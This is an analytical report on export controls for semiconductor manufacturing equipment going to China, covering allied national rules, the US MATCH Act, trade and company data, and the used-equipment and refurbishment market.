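McGuire told Congress that allies largely leave servicing and components unrestricted. Dutch law does leave most pumps, power supplies and rings unrestricted. As he acknowledges, it controls specially designed parts, which include some of those a scanner needs most. He is also right that the Netherlands doesn't forbid servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* likewise says the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even where they would no longer allow the sale. But his claim is slightly overstated, because the Dutch government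 can slow or stop many repairs by refusing licences for parts and software. At least for newer scanners, it has the power McGuire wants it to use, but it has mostly chosen to let the work continue.

### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The ministry added electron microscopes designed for imaging chips in September 2024 and more chip-related items in 2025.

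Like the Dutch rules, the Japanese list doesn't name China. METI offers simpler licences for exports of the 23 items to 42 countries and regions. China is not among them, so exporters need an individual licence for each Chinese sale. The list matters a great deal for etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies, but much less for the ordinary parts that smaller Japanese firms make.

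A Japanese broker has to classify a used machine before exporting it. The manufacturer normally supplies the classification for a new machine, but for a twenty-year-old one with several upgrades, the broker may have to ask a manufacturer that has no stake in the sale, or work it out alone. METI also publishes a list of foreign organisations of concern, which it originally drew up because of weapons of mass destruction. An exporter with a customer on that list needs a licence even for many uncontrolled goods, unless the goods clearly have nothing to do with such weapons.

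Japanese law controls repair through the know-how needed to use a listed machine, which can itself need a licence. The minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a lawfully exported machine is exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover work that makes the machine perform better than it did when first supplied. In principle, Japan separates repair from upgrades much as the Dutch reportedly do, but without the 1% allowance.

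### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export goods on its list of "strategic items", which mainly follows international export control agreements. The most relevant of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it has hardly kept up with recent controls on chipmaking. Much of the equipment that Japan independently added to its control list in 2023 was therefore missing from the Korean list. For unlisted goods, an exporter needs a licence if there is reason to suspect they will be used for weapons.

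According to press reports in 2024, US officials asked South Korea that year to restrict equipment and technology for logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM beyond 18 nanometres, close to the American thresholds. They also raised spare parts and servicing. South Korea matters for spare parts and used equipment because its suppliers make parts for many foreign machines and its two large memory makers retire a lot of equipment. The US did not grant South Korea an exemption that December, which suggests that Seoul had not adopted controls that Washington considered equivalent.

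Taiwan's rules are more openly aimed at China. Besides a general list of "strategic high-tech commodities" based on the EU's, Taiwan has long required permits for about a dozen kinds of wafer-making equipment going to mainland China, including etching, deposition and lithography machines. These categories are broad, so even an old machine that Japan would allow to be exported freely may need a permit. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies now need government approval to export high-tech goods to them.

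Taiwan's rule is the clearest of the four for a broker to follow, because the broker can look up the buyer's name. But as with the American Entity List, this doesn't help much if the buyer is an unlisted affiliate or another dealer.

### What the MATCH Act would cover

Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill (H.R. 8170) on 2 April 2026. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. ChinaTalk considers the Senate version, S. 4281, identical in substance, though the Senate bill puts more weight on "positive incentives" for allies.

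The House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft from late March, combines a country-wide ban with a stricter ban for certain factories. Exporters could apply for a licence under either ban, but officials would have to follow a "policy of denial".

The country-wide ban would cover chipmaking equipment and components that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. From the start, the list would include all immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition machines, and the deposition and etching tools that make vertical connections through a chip. The draft includes them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would matter most for the used market, because the oldest immersion scanners fall outside the Dutch overlay limit.

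For parts, the test would separate a wafer stage, which China struggles to make, from a simple focus ring, which Chinese firms can probably make well enough. But the draft covers by default everything in three broad entries of the US control list, including components, until officials remove it.

The factory ban covers a wider range of items. Licences would normally be unavailable for any "applicable item", which means anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules. This includes foreign products with any controlled American content, or with a chip that was presumably made with American technology. A Japanese pump with an electronic controller would qualify.

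The ban would apply to factories making advanced chips and to any site that certain companies own, control or have ever owned. These companies are Huawei, Hua Hong, every Chinese toolmaker and those named in an earlier defence act, which ChinaTalk identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban would also cover their affiliates, joint ventures and research partners. That would go well beyond the suspended 50% rule, since a small shareholding or a development agreement could be enough to bring a company under the ban. The toolmaker AMEC, which BIS left off the Entity List in December 2024, would also be covered.

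The draft defines servicing as in-person or remote work, including calibration, repair, refurbishing, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. Most accounts of the bill, including Sjoerdsma (2026) in a second set of answers to parliament, describe the servicing limits as applying to certain customers. The draft may go further, because its definition of country-wide controls also mentions servicing. An ordinary Chinese factory with an immersion scanner could therefore lose ASML's support. Both bans exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

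The table compares the usual position now with the March draft, assuming the seller's government refuses to align its rules and the US government intervenes.

| Sale or job | Now | Under the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Used early immersion scanner from the Netherlands to an ordinary Chinese factory | No Dutch licence if its overlay is worse than 2.4 nm | Licence, refused |
| ASML repair of an immersion scanner at an ordinary Chinese factory | Allowed, but some parts and software need a Dutch licence | Apparently licence, refused |
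| The same repair at SMIC | Allowed on the same terms | Licence, refused |
| Ordinary Japanese pump to an ordinary Chinese factory | No licence | Probably no licence |
| The same pump to an unlisted SMIC affiliate making older chips | No licence | Licence, refused, if the pump has a link to US technology |
| The same pump to a Chinese toolmaker | No licence | Licence, refused, on the same condition |

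### The 150-day deadline

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US officials would have to list the equipment and factories it covers. Meanwhile they would negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes covered equipment and isn't a country of concern. By day 150 they would have to certify to Congress that all these countries had adopted matching controls, or name those that had not.

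The US would issue its own rules for the countries on that list, covering exports of machines, components and other applicable items. It could claim jurisdiction over the goods directly, or restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rules could in theory face fines, loss of access to American technology and seizure of assets.

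The draft US bill accepts allied controls that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the Netherlands could keep its country-neutral law and refuse every application for China. Servicing would be harder to restrict this way, because an engineer who brings only tools and knowledge currently rarely needs a Dutch licence.

The draft seems to leave a gap for brokers. Its export rules apply to countries that make covered equipment, which excludes a country whose dealers only trade in used machines. A Japanese etching machine resold from such a country might escape the new export rules, unless existing US rules already applied to it. The servicing ban would apply to repairers from any country.

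### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows that members worked from a replacement text by Baumgartner and adopted another of his amendments by voice vote. Scott Perry, another Republican, withdrew an amendment.

The summary doesn't explain the changes, but later accounts suggest that the main provisions survived. In May and June Sjoerdsma was still describing country-wide controls, servicing licences that officials would refuse by default, and American action if allies missed the deadline. The expiry date is worth checking in any final text, because the March draft would lapse after five years, whereas ChinaTalk writes of controls "carved into stone".

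Most of the other export control bills that day passed almost unanimously. Several would strengthen enforcement by putting more BIS officers abroad, raising civil penalties, rewarding whistleblowers and allowing ten years instead of five to bring a case. These could affect a small parts broker as much as MATCH would, because they would make it more likely that someone notices a sale that is illegal under existing rules.

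### The case for the bill

Supporters want to close the gap between American and allied controls. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill would limit China's access to the most critical machines and parts. Baumgartner wants the US and its allies to move "in lockstep".

The argument is strongest for servicing, where US rules restrict American companies but not ASML or Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China provides up to 25% of some allied companies' income and considers it unfair that American firms are shut out of this work. It also expects the servicing limits to have more effect than the bill's other provisions.

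There is also a reasonable case for the bill's breadth. A rule that covers a whole corporate group would spare sellers from guessing whether a pump will stay with the affiliate that bought it. Congress has also been waiting for some time. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had substantively updated the equipment controls since December 2024, and years of talks with allies had achieved little.

Under the March draft of the bill, a laser that Cymer or Gigaphoton supplies for an ASML scanner at SMIC would be an applicable item, and installing it would be servicing. ChinaTalk doubts that the bill's language settles how it would treat such third-company parts, but the March draft is clearer than ChinaTalk suggests. It is much less certain that an administration would enforce this against Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do no more than the minimum.

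### Dutch, Chinese and industry objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach, which it told Politico was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma shares the general American concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but says that each country is responsible for its own export controls. He describes the Dutch approach as "surgical" and based on specific security risks.

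He also told parliament that the restrictions go too far because they include technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The March draft supports his complaint. A PAS 5500 in an old SMIC factory cannot make AI processors, but it could lose its foreign parts and repairs under the factory ban. Supporters can answer that companies in the same group can move parts between them, though that is a weak argument for parts that only fit a PAS 5500.

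*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports the minister's warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China. That is a worst case, since the draft bill exempts foreign-owned factories and lets officials remove less advanced equipment from the list. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China and had total sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, so $9 billion must be close to a full year of its sales there.

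Dutch MPs asked twice whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts with Chinese customers. Sjoerdsma didn't answer directly, and said the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions. He said European law offers ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial measures, but would not speculate about using them.

Beijing condemned the American plans as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China could also retaliate against companies that comply. Sjoerdsma told parliament that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws, and that China plans to list organisations and individuals who help carry out those laws. ASML could therefore face American penalties if it kept servicing SMIC's scanners and Chinese penalties if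 it stopped.

Allies have refused to go along with US restrictions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk, which describes this precedent, argues that MATCH would cause less of a rift because it follows years of negotiation and threatens a few companies' income more than any country's security. The Dutch reaction since that assessment suggests it was somewhat optimistic.

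### Where the bill stands

By July, members of Congress were trying to put three China-related export control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

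*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists MATCH as one of the three bills. The other two, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, deal with AI chips themselves. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Bloomberg expected the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final package is very likely to become law.

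The Dutch government is still trying to stop the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in late November that the aim was to make sure it did not pass, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). On 7 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington that week.

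Faisal reports that negotiators softened the wording on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Allies would still have 150 days to align their controls. But the March draft already provided for licences, and was a ban in practice only because it included an instruction to refuse them. The new wording makes little difference unless negotiators removed that instruction. Without it, the administration could approve ASML's repairs one by one, much as BIS has done with equipment for SMIC.

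## What trade statistics and company accounts show

Customs figures and company accounts are the best public measure of how much chipmaking equipment reaches China. They are fairly good for new machines and large companies, but patchy for parts. They are almost useless for used machines, because customs codes classify machines by what they do, regardless of age.

Customs services share a system of six-digit codes, to which each country can add its own digits. Heading 8486 covers machines used solely or mainly to make wafers, chips or flat panel displays. Within it, code 8486.20 is for machines that make chips and 8486.90 is for parts and accessories. Japan's import tariff has a single line for all chipmaking machines (kanzei.or.jp, *HS Code 8486.20*) and another for all parts, with kilograms as the only unit of quantity (kanzei.or.jp, *HS Code 8486.90*). China's codes are more detailed. David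 and Stewart (2024) use them to separate etching machines, deposition machines, ion implanters and two kinds of lithography equipment in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, a study for the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator.

None of these lines separates used machines from new ones, and no large trading country seems to publish figures that do. China's customs service could probably produce such figures, since importers have to declare used machinery and inspectors check it under separate rules. In the current statistics, a ten-year-old etching machine from a closed Japanese factory and a new one from Tokyo Electron appear as the same kind of item at different prices.

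The parts code, 8486.90, misses many parts. Under the system's general rules, an item that has its own heading is usually classified there, whatever machine it is for. Vacuum pumps have their own heading, lasers have another, and ceramic chamber parts usually count as ceramics. So the parts code would include a wafer stage but probably not the pump, the laser or the ceramic ring, which are some of the parts a factory replaces most often. It also includes items unrelated to repairs at chip factories, such as subcomponents that toolmakers buy to build new machines and parts for machines that make display screens.

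### China's imports of machines and parts

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources, followed by Singapore and the United States. For scale, the industry association SEMI (2026) put worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment that year at $135.1 billion.

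These totals depend on which codes the analyst includes. For 2024, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) gives $49.2 billion. TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) cites a Chinese customs total of $47.1 billion, of which $14.3 billion came from Japan. Silverado also counts some testing and inspection instruments from outside heading 8486, which may account for the difference. David and Stewart also warn that the codes include machines for making solar panels.

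China imported $4.16 billion of goods under the parts code, 8486.90, in 2023, according to the trade data site OEC's *Machines and apparatus of heading 8486*. That was equal to about a tenth of its total equipment imports that year. Taiwan imported the same amount of parts and South Korea slightly more. David and Stewart found that the United States was the largest supplier of these parts, followed by Japan and South Korea.

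The US could come first a year after the controls of October 2022 because most Chinese factories could still buy ordinary American parts without a licence. The code also covers stock that an American toolmaker sends to its own depot in China. The figures don't identify the buyers, so they can't show how much went to restricted factories, lawfully or not.

The 2023 breakdown also predates the December 2024 rules, which put most of China's large toolmakers on the Entity List. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, says in Nikkei Asia's April 2026 analysis *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* that Europe and Japan can replace many of the American parts these toolmakers have lost. If he is right, later figures should show Japanese and European parts gaining on American ones. Most of this trade would use a legal gap, such as the one that allows the sale of a Japanese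 pump to a listed factory, and much of it would fall outside 8486.90.

A year's imports are also a poor guide to what factories used that year. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a think tank report from late 2024, describes Chinese chipmakers buying machines ahead of expected controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch deposition company ASM said that customers in China were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they had bought early. A fall in parts imports after 2024 could therefore mean that controls were starting to work, or only that factories were using up their stockpiles.

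### One used scanner in several countries' statistics

In the following invented example, every step is lawful. A South Korean factory retires an older dry DUV scanner, which ASML built in the Netherlands, and sells it to a broker in Singapore for $5 million. The broker replaces some worn parts and sells the scanner for $8 million to an ordinary Chinese factory that makes older chips.

South Korea records an export of $5 million and Singapore records one of $8 million, so world export totals include $13 million for one machine that never sold for more than $8 million. China's import statistics normally go by country of origin, so China records $8 million of imports from the Netherlands, although the machine was shipped from Singapore. Compared with China's figures, Singapore's exports to China look $8 million too high and Dutch exports look $8 million too low.

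The declared value can mislead too. If the broker bills $3 million separately for installing the scanner in China, the customs value may drop to $5 million. If the laser ships as a separate consignment, part of the value is recorded under another customs code. An analyst who sees only "lithography machine, $5 million" can't tell whether the machine was a cheap old model, a newer one with parts missing or an expensive one with a false invoice.

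In 2023 Singapore reported $9.0 billion of equipment exports to China, but China reported only $6.9 billion of imports from Singapore. Hong Kong reported $2.4 billion of exports to China, also far more than China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. David and Stewart infer that some of these goods were re-exports, made elsewhere and passed on. This is reasonable, but the goods could as easily be new machines from a manufacturer's regional warehouse as used ones from a broker.

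Gaps in the narrower parts code would be even weaker evidence. In a briefing on car parts, USITC, the US government's trade analysis agency, notes that discrepancies between two countries' figures tend to grow as the category gets narrower. China's reported exports of car parts to the United States in 2024 were 23% higher than the matching American import figure, and most of that difference can be explained without smuggling.

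If the Chinese factory later moves the scanner to a restricted factory across town, no country's trade figures change, because the scanner doesn't cross a border. The move could still be diversion, depending on what the parties had declared and which country's rules covered the machine.

### The shift to Malaysia and Singapore

Nikkei's analysis of Chinese customs data found that imports of chipmaking equipment from Singapore rose by more than 17% in 2025, to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34%, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017.

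The $9.1 billion is the correct sum, but it covers everything in Nikkei's category that came from the two countries, including machines from non-American companies such as ASM, which manufactures in Singapore. Nikkei also seems to have used a narrow set of codes. Silverado puts the US share of China's 2025 imports at 9%, or about $4.6 billion, which is more than twice Nikkei's figure. David and Stewart put imports from Singapore at $6.9 billion in 2023, already more than Nikkei recorded for 2025. If Nikkei left out parts and inspection instruments, where American suppliers are strong, that would explain much of the difference. The direction of change in Nikkei's figures is probably reliable, but the amounts shouldn't be mixed with Silverado's.

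Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that the main cause was new factories. Lam Research is building a lot of capacity in Malaysia because its American plants can't meet demand, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* reported the same findings but described the American tools as "routed through" the two countries, which suggests that the machines came from elsewhere. Nikkei's article doesn't allege evasion.

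Most of the evidence favours Shi's explanation. Singapore and Malaysia supply China with the types of machine that the American companies make. In 2023 Singapore was China's largest supplier of chemical vapour deposition machines, and Malaysia was one of its two largest suppliers of plasma etching machines. Imports from the two countries rose by at least $2.5 billion in 2025, while direct American imports fell by only about $1 billion, so rerouting the lost American shipments could explain less than half of the increase. The companies also report their Chinese sales openly. Applied, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, about $8 billion more than Nikkei's figures for all three countries combined. The difference would include services, which don't pass through customs, and goods from the companies' plants in other countries.

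Rerouting surely happens to some extent, as the gap in Singapore's figures suggests. But if Nikkei used China's usual country-of-origin figures, a machine made in California that only passed through Singapore should have counted as American, unless someone falsely declared its origin. Nikkei says its figures are based on where shipments originated, which doesn't make clear whether they follow that method. USITC similarly warns that in American import records, the country of origin can differ from the country where the ship was loaded.

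Better data could distinguish between the two explanations. Singapore publishes re-exports separately from exports of goods made there, so a breakdown of its shipments to China under 8486.20 would help. Shipment records that gave each machine's serial number and place of manufacture would mostly settle the question. Neither would show whether a sale was legal, which also depends on the buyer and any licence.

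The sharp rise came in the first full year after the December 2024 rules began to cover American toolmakers' subsidiaries in the two countries. This timing makes it more likely that most of the machines went to buyers legally allowed to have them.

### What manufacturers earn from parts and repair

Company accounts give a better idea of the lawful parts business than customs figures do, though each company defines the category differently. ASML's category, "installed base management", covers servicing, parts and upgrades. Applied Materials reported parts together with services, factory software and some older-generation machines. Lam's customer-support figure includes its Reliant machines, some of them refurbished.

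| Company | Period | Parts, service and related revenue | Share of company's revenue | China's share of this revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2024 | €6.5 billion | 23% | Roughly a fifth, by subtraction |
| Applied Materials | Fiscal 2024 | $6.2 billion | 23% | Not published separately |
| Lam Research | Quarter to June 2026 | $2.47 billion | 37% | Not published separately |

ASML's accounts suggest that servicing, parts and upgrades in China brought in roughly €1 billion to €1.5 billion in 2024, about an eighth of the company's sales there. China made up about 41% of ASML's €21.8 billion in machine sales and 36% of its €28.3 billion in total sales, and the estimate is the difference between those two amounts. The share is low because China was buying so many new machines, and it should rise as warranties end and the machines age.

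ASML's worldwide income from servicing was 23% of its sales in 2024, so ChinaTalk's estimate that servicing in China alone provides up to 25% of some allied companies' income looks too high for ASML.

Some of the work doesn't appear in customs data. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML's annual report for 2024 highlights seven repair centres, including one in Beijing. If engineers there rebuild a failed module and return it to a Chinese factory, only a few components, if any, cross the border. CSIS says toolmakers' service businesses also train customers to get the most out of their machines, which is valuable to factories but doesn't appear in trade figures.

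These accounts exclude what brokers, independent repairers, and makers of pumps and power supplies earn by selling directly to factories, so the original manufacturers' revenue is a minimum estimate of the total parts and repair trade.

### What the Select Committee learned from the toolmakers

The Select Committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) has the best public figures on which Chinese companies buy from the large toolmakers. Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron all gave the committee sales data that they don't normally publish. Together they earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue, 36% of ASML's and 36% of Applied's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), which cites the study.

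The committee took the companies' figures as accurate and added up financial years that end in different months, so $38 billion is an approximate total for 2024. The committee recommends much tighter controls, often in heated language, but it says plainly that it did not look for illegal sales and doesn't accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

The $38 billion covers "products and services", and the study doesn't separate parts and servicing from machines. If all five companies had the same mix in China as ASML does there, parts and servicing would come to a little under $5 billion. If their mix in China instead matched ASML's and Applied's worldwide mix, the total would be nearly $9 billion. The real figure is probably in that range, though Lam's higher share could push it up.

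The committee also counted sales to "restricted entities", a category it defines more broadly than the Entity List. The category includes companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, as well as known affiliates. Many of these sales needed no US licence, especially when the seller was Dutch or Japanese.

ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to companies that were restricted at the time more than tripled from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, ASML's sales to these companies were $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron's were $1.23 billion. The three American companies' sales to them were $786 million, 56% less than in 2022. One of the study's footnotes gives a different trend for the American companies, but the 56% fall is consistent with the revenue shares in the main text.

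The tripling is real, but it overstates how much the companies' behaviour changed. These sales grew by only 50% as a share of the two companies' Chinese revenue, so the companies' total sales to China at least doubled. The list of restricted companies also got longer. BIS added the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so a Dutch machine sold to YMTC counted as a restricted sale in summer 2023 but not in summer 2022. Another of the committee's measures avoids this problem by applying the February 2025 list to every year. On that measure, combined sales by ASML, Tokyo Electron, Lam and KLA more than doubled.

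Lam's figures show how sales can shift to companies that are not yet restricted. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies on the February 2025 list rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, several of which BIS listed only in December 2024, were replacing those already listed. If so, Lam could legally sell to each newer company until BIS listed it.

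Early data for 2025 showed ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies falling somewhat but staying above 2022 levels. The committee couldn't tell whether the drop was a lasting change or a delay in orders.

Licence records in the study are one of the few direct signs of demand for repair. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. The same applications also named ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China as end users. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. The committee concludes that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet all of these factories' maintenance needs. The applications suggest that some of the parts or equipment came under US jurisdiction, but most of ASML's shipments leave from the Netherlands and don't need BIS's approval.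 The lack of a US licence therefore doesn't show that the factories went without repairs.

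## What dealers and chipmakers report about the used-machine market

Customs codes don't separate used machines from new ones, and no country seems to keep a public register of sales, so most public knowledge of this market comes from the people who trade in it. Dealers and leasing companies talk to reporters mainly when business is good, and they gain if buyers expect prices to keep rising. A few refurbishers have published audited accounts to list on a stock exchange. These accounts are more reliable but cover only a small part of the market.

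The size of the used-machine market is uncertain because recent figures are hard to find. The 2022 share prospectus of Zhuohai Technology, a refurbisher in the eastern Chinese city of Wuxi, cites SEMI data that put worldwide sales of retired chipmaking equipment at $6 billion in 2010. SEMI put 2025 sales of new machines at $135 billion.

### How a used machine changes hands

A chipmaker that no longer needs a machine can move it to another line, store it, sell it back to the original manufacturer or put it on the market. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, traditionally sold their old machines in bundles to dealers, who then auctioned them, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the trade news site Mobile World Live. Bundling clears a production line quickly, but the chipmaker gives up control over who finally buys the machines.

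Other owners hire a reseller. In *Make Surplus a Strategic Lever, not a Lost Opportunity*, the American firm Liquidity Services offers to sell machines without the owner having to move them first. It catalogues the equipment, markets it and handles the transaction through to final payment. It also advertises its care with calibration records and export controls, which matter more when the buyer is far away.

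Zhuohai Technology refurbishes machines that measure and inspect wafers. Its annual report for 2025 describes how it buys used ones. Before making an offer, the company considers a machine's model, age and faults, the generation of chips it can handle, the likely cost of restoring it and the asking price. It then buys at auction, by competitive bidding or through negotiation, from chip factories and international traders.

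Once the machine arrives, engineers check whether anything is missing, repair the faults, restore its accuracy and adapt it to the customer's production line. Zhuohai's customers put the refurbished machine through the same acceptance tests as a new one and expect the refurbisher to maintain it afterwards.

Speed is one of the main reasons to buy used machines. In 2022 dealers could supply one in about a month, while a new machine took a year to a year and a half, according to Nikkei Asia's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*. The one-month figure probably applies to machines in stock and sold as is. Refurbishing takes longer, and refurbishers hold a lot of stock. Zhuohai held 884 million yuan of stock at the end of 2025, almost three years' worth of sales measured at cost.

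Refurbishers often sell to Chinese traders, who resell the machines to factories. Such traders accounted for 58% of Zhuohai's sales in 2021 and 43% in the first half of 2022. In most cases the trader already has a buyer, and Zhuohai delivers the machine to that buyer's factory and installs it. The refurbisher therefore usually knows where the machine ends up, but a foreign chipmaker that sold it to a dealer two or three steps earlier may not.

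### Who earns what

A reseller that never owns the machine earns a fee and takes little risk, while a trader buys the machine and hopes to sell it for more. The best-known trader, SurplusGLOBAL of South Korea, had a gross margin of 14% in the year to June 2025 and made a small loss after its other expenses, according to the investor site Simply Wall St.

Refurbishers have earned far more on each sale. The table combines Zhuohai's accounts with 2024 prices from ijiwei, a Chinese chip industry news site. The last column is an estimate, made by applying Zhuohai's overall margin to its average price.

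| Year | Average price of a refurbished machine | Gross margin | Implied cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.3 million yuan | 72% | 0.7 million yuan |
| 2020 | 3.1 million yuan | 63% | 1.1 million yuan |
| 2021 | 3.6 million yuan | 63% | 1.3 million yuan |
| 2024 | 9.1 million yuan | 47% | 4.9 million yuan |

Materials, chiefly the old machines, made up 84 to 91% of Zhuohai's costs in the years its prospectus covers, so in 2021 it spent around 1.2 million yuan on the machine and parts for an average sale of 3.6 million. The difference paid for skilled work and also reflected how few firms in China could do it.

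By 2024 each machine cost Zhuohai more than three times as much, and in 2025 its margin fell again, to 38%. Some of the cost increase comes from buying more advanced and expensive models. Zhuohai blamed the industry cycle for its lower profit in 2024. Another likely reason is that owners have learned what their old machines are worth. If SurplusGLOBAL's thin margin is typical of traders, most of the extra money has gone to the chipmakers that retire the machines.

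### Dealers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

In Japan, leasing companies are as important as specialist dealers. They buy machines that advanced chipmakers no longer use and resell them to makers of simpler chips. Nikkei Asia's 2022 article quotes the dealers Hightec Systems and SurplusGLOBAL Japan and two leasing companies, Mitsubishi HC Capital and Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing. Large financial groups like these two have compliance departments and reputations to protect, which may make them more careful than small brokers, though there is little public evidence either way.

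SurplusGLOBAL says it has traded more than 60,000 machines in 26 years (SurplusGLOBAL, 2026), or about 2,300 a year. A South Korean analyst called it the world's largest trader of used chipmaking equipment in *Surplus Global, Expansion of China's Semiconductor Equipment Used Market*, an August 2023 stock market column in Asia Business Daily. Yet it had only 75 employees and annual revenue of 235.7 billion won (roughly $170 million), less than 3% of even the 2010 estimate for the world market. The trade must be very fragmented, or much of it must bypass independent traders.

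The company used to buy machines and parts and resell them itself. It is now becoming a marketplace where about 100 registered sellers sell directly, according to *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다* (Park Yu-min, 2026) in the Korean trade paper ETNews. The company planned to open a new site of about 43,000 square metres in Yongin, south of Seoul, in September 2026, with one whole floor for displaying and trading parts. When a manufacturer has discontinued a model or cut back its support, Park writes, technicians call one supplier after another for a single part while the machine stands idle.

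In August 2026 SurplusGLOBAL valued the machines and parts for sale on its website at more than $1 billion. This is the value of goods on offer, so it can't be compared with annual sales. The company also offers "equipment harvesting", which means taking parts out of old machines for resale, so a machine that nobody wants whole can keep several others running.

SurplusGLOBAL openly markets to Chinese customers. Its *We are participating in SEMICON CHINA 2026* (2025) invited them to a stand at the Shanghai trade fair in March, and in August the company launched a shop inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The company advertises older equipment, and most Chinese factories that use such equipment can legally buy it.

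Taiwan is both a source of machines and a place to trade them. SurplusGLOBAL has a team there and wants to introduce online bidding. Local firms include 科诚科技, which has sold and refurbished used measuring machines since 2005. Taiwan's broad permit rules may put these dealers at a disadvantage to Japanese ones when they sell old machines to mainland China.

The United States and Europe supply fewer used machines than Asia does, at least to Zhuohai. Asia supplied 67% of Zhuohai's retired machines in 2021, 82% in 2022 and 73% in the first nine months of 2023, according to a supplementary legal opinion by its lawyers, Grandall (2024). The main sources were South Korea, the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Specialist American refurbishers such as Metrology Equipment Services compete with Zhuohai. There is little public information on independent European dealers, but much more on ASML's refurbishing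 business.

### Refurbishers inside China

Zhuohai is unusually well documented because it has tried twice to list on a major stock exchange. KrASIA's *Zhuohai makes second IPO push as China doubles down on chips* reports that it applied to Shenzhen's ChiNext board in June 2022 and that the process ended in January 2023. Laoyaoba, another Chinese industry site, links the failure partly to Zhuohai's reliance on refurbishing, which still brought in 92% of its main revenue in 2024. The company applied to the Beijing exchange in 2025.

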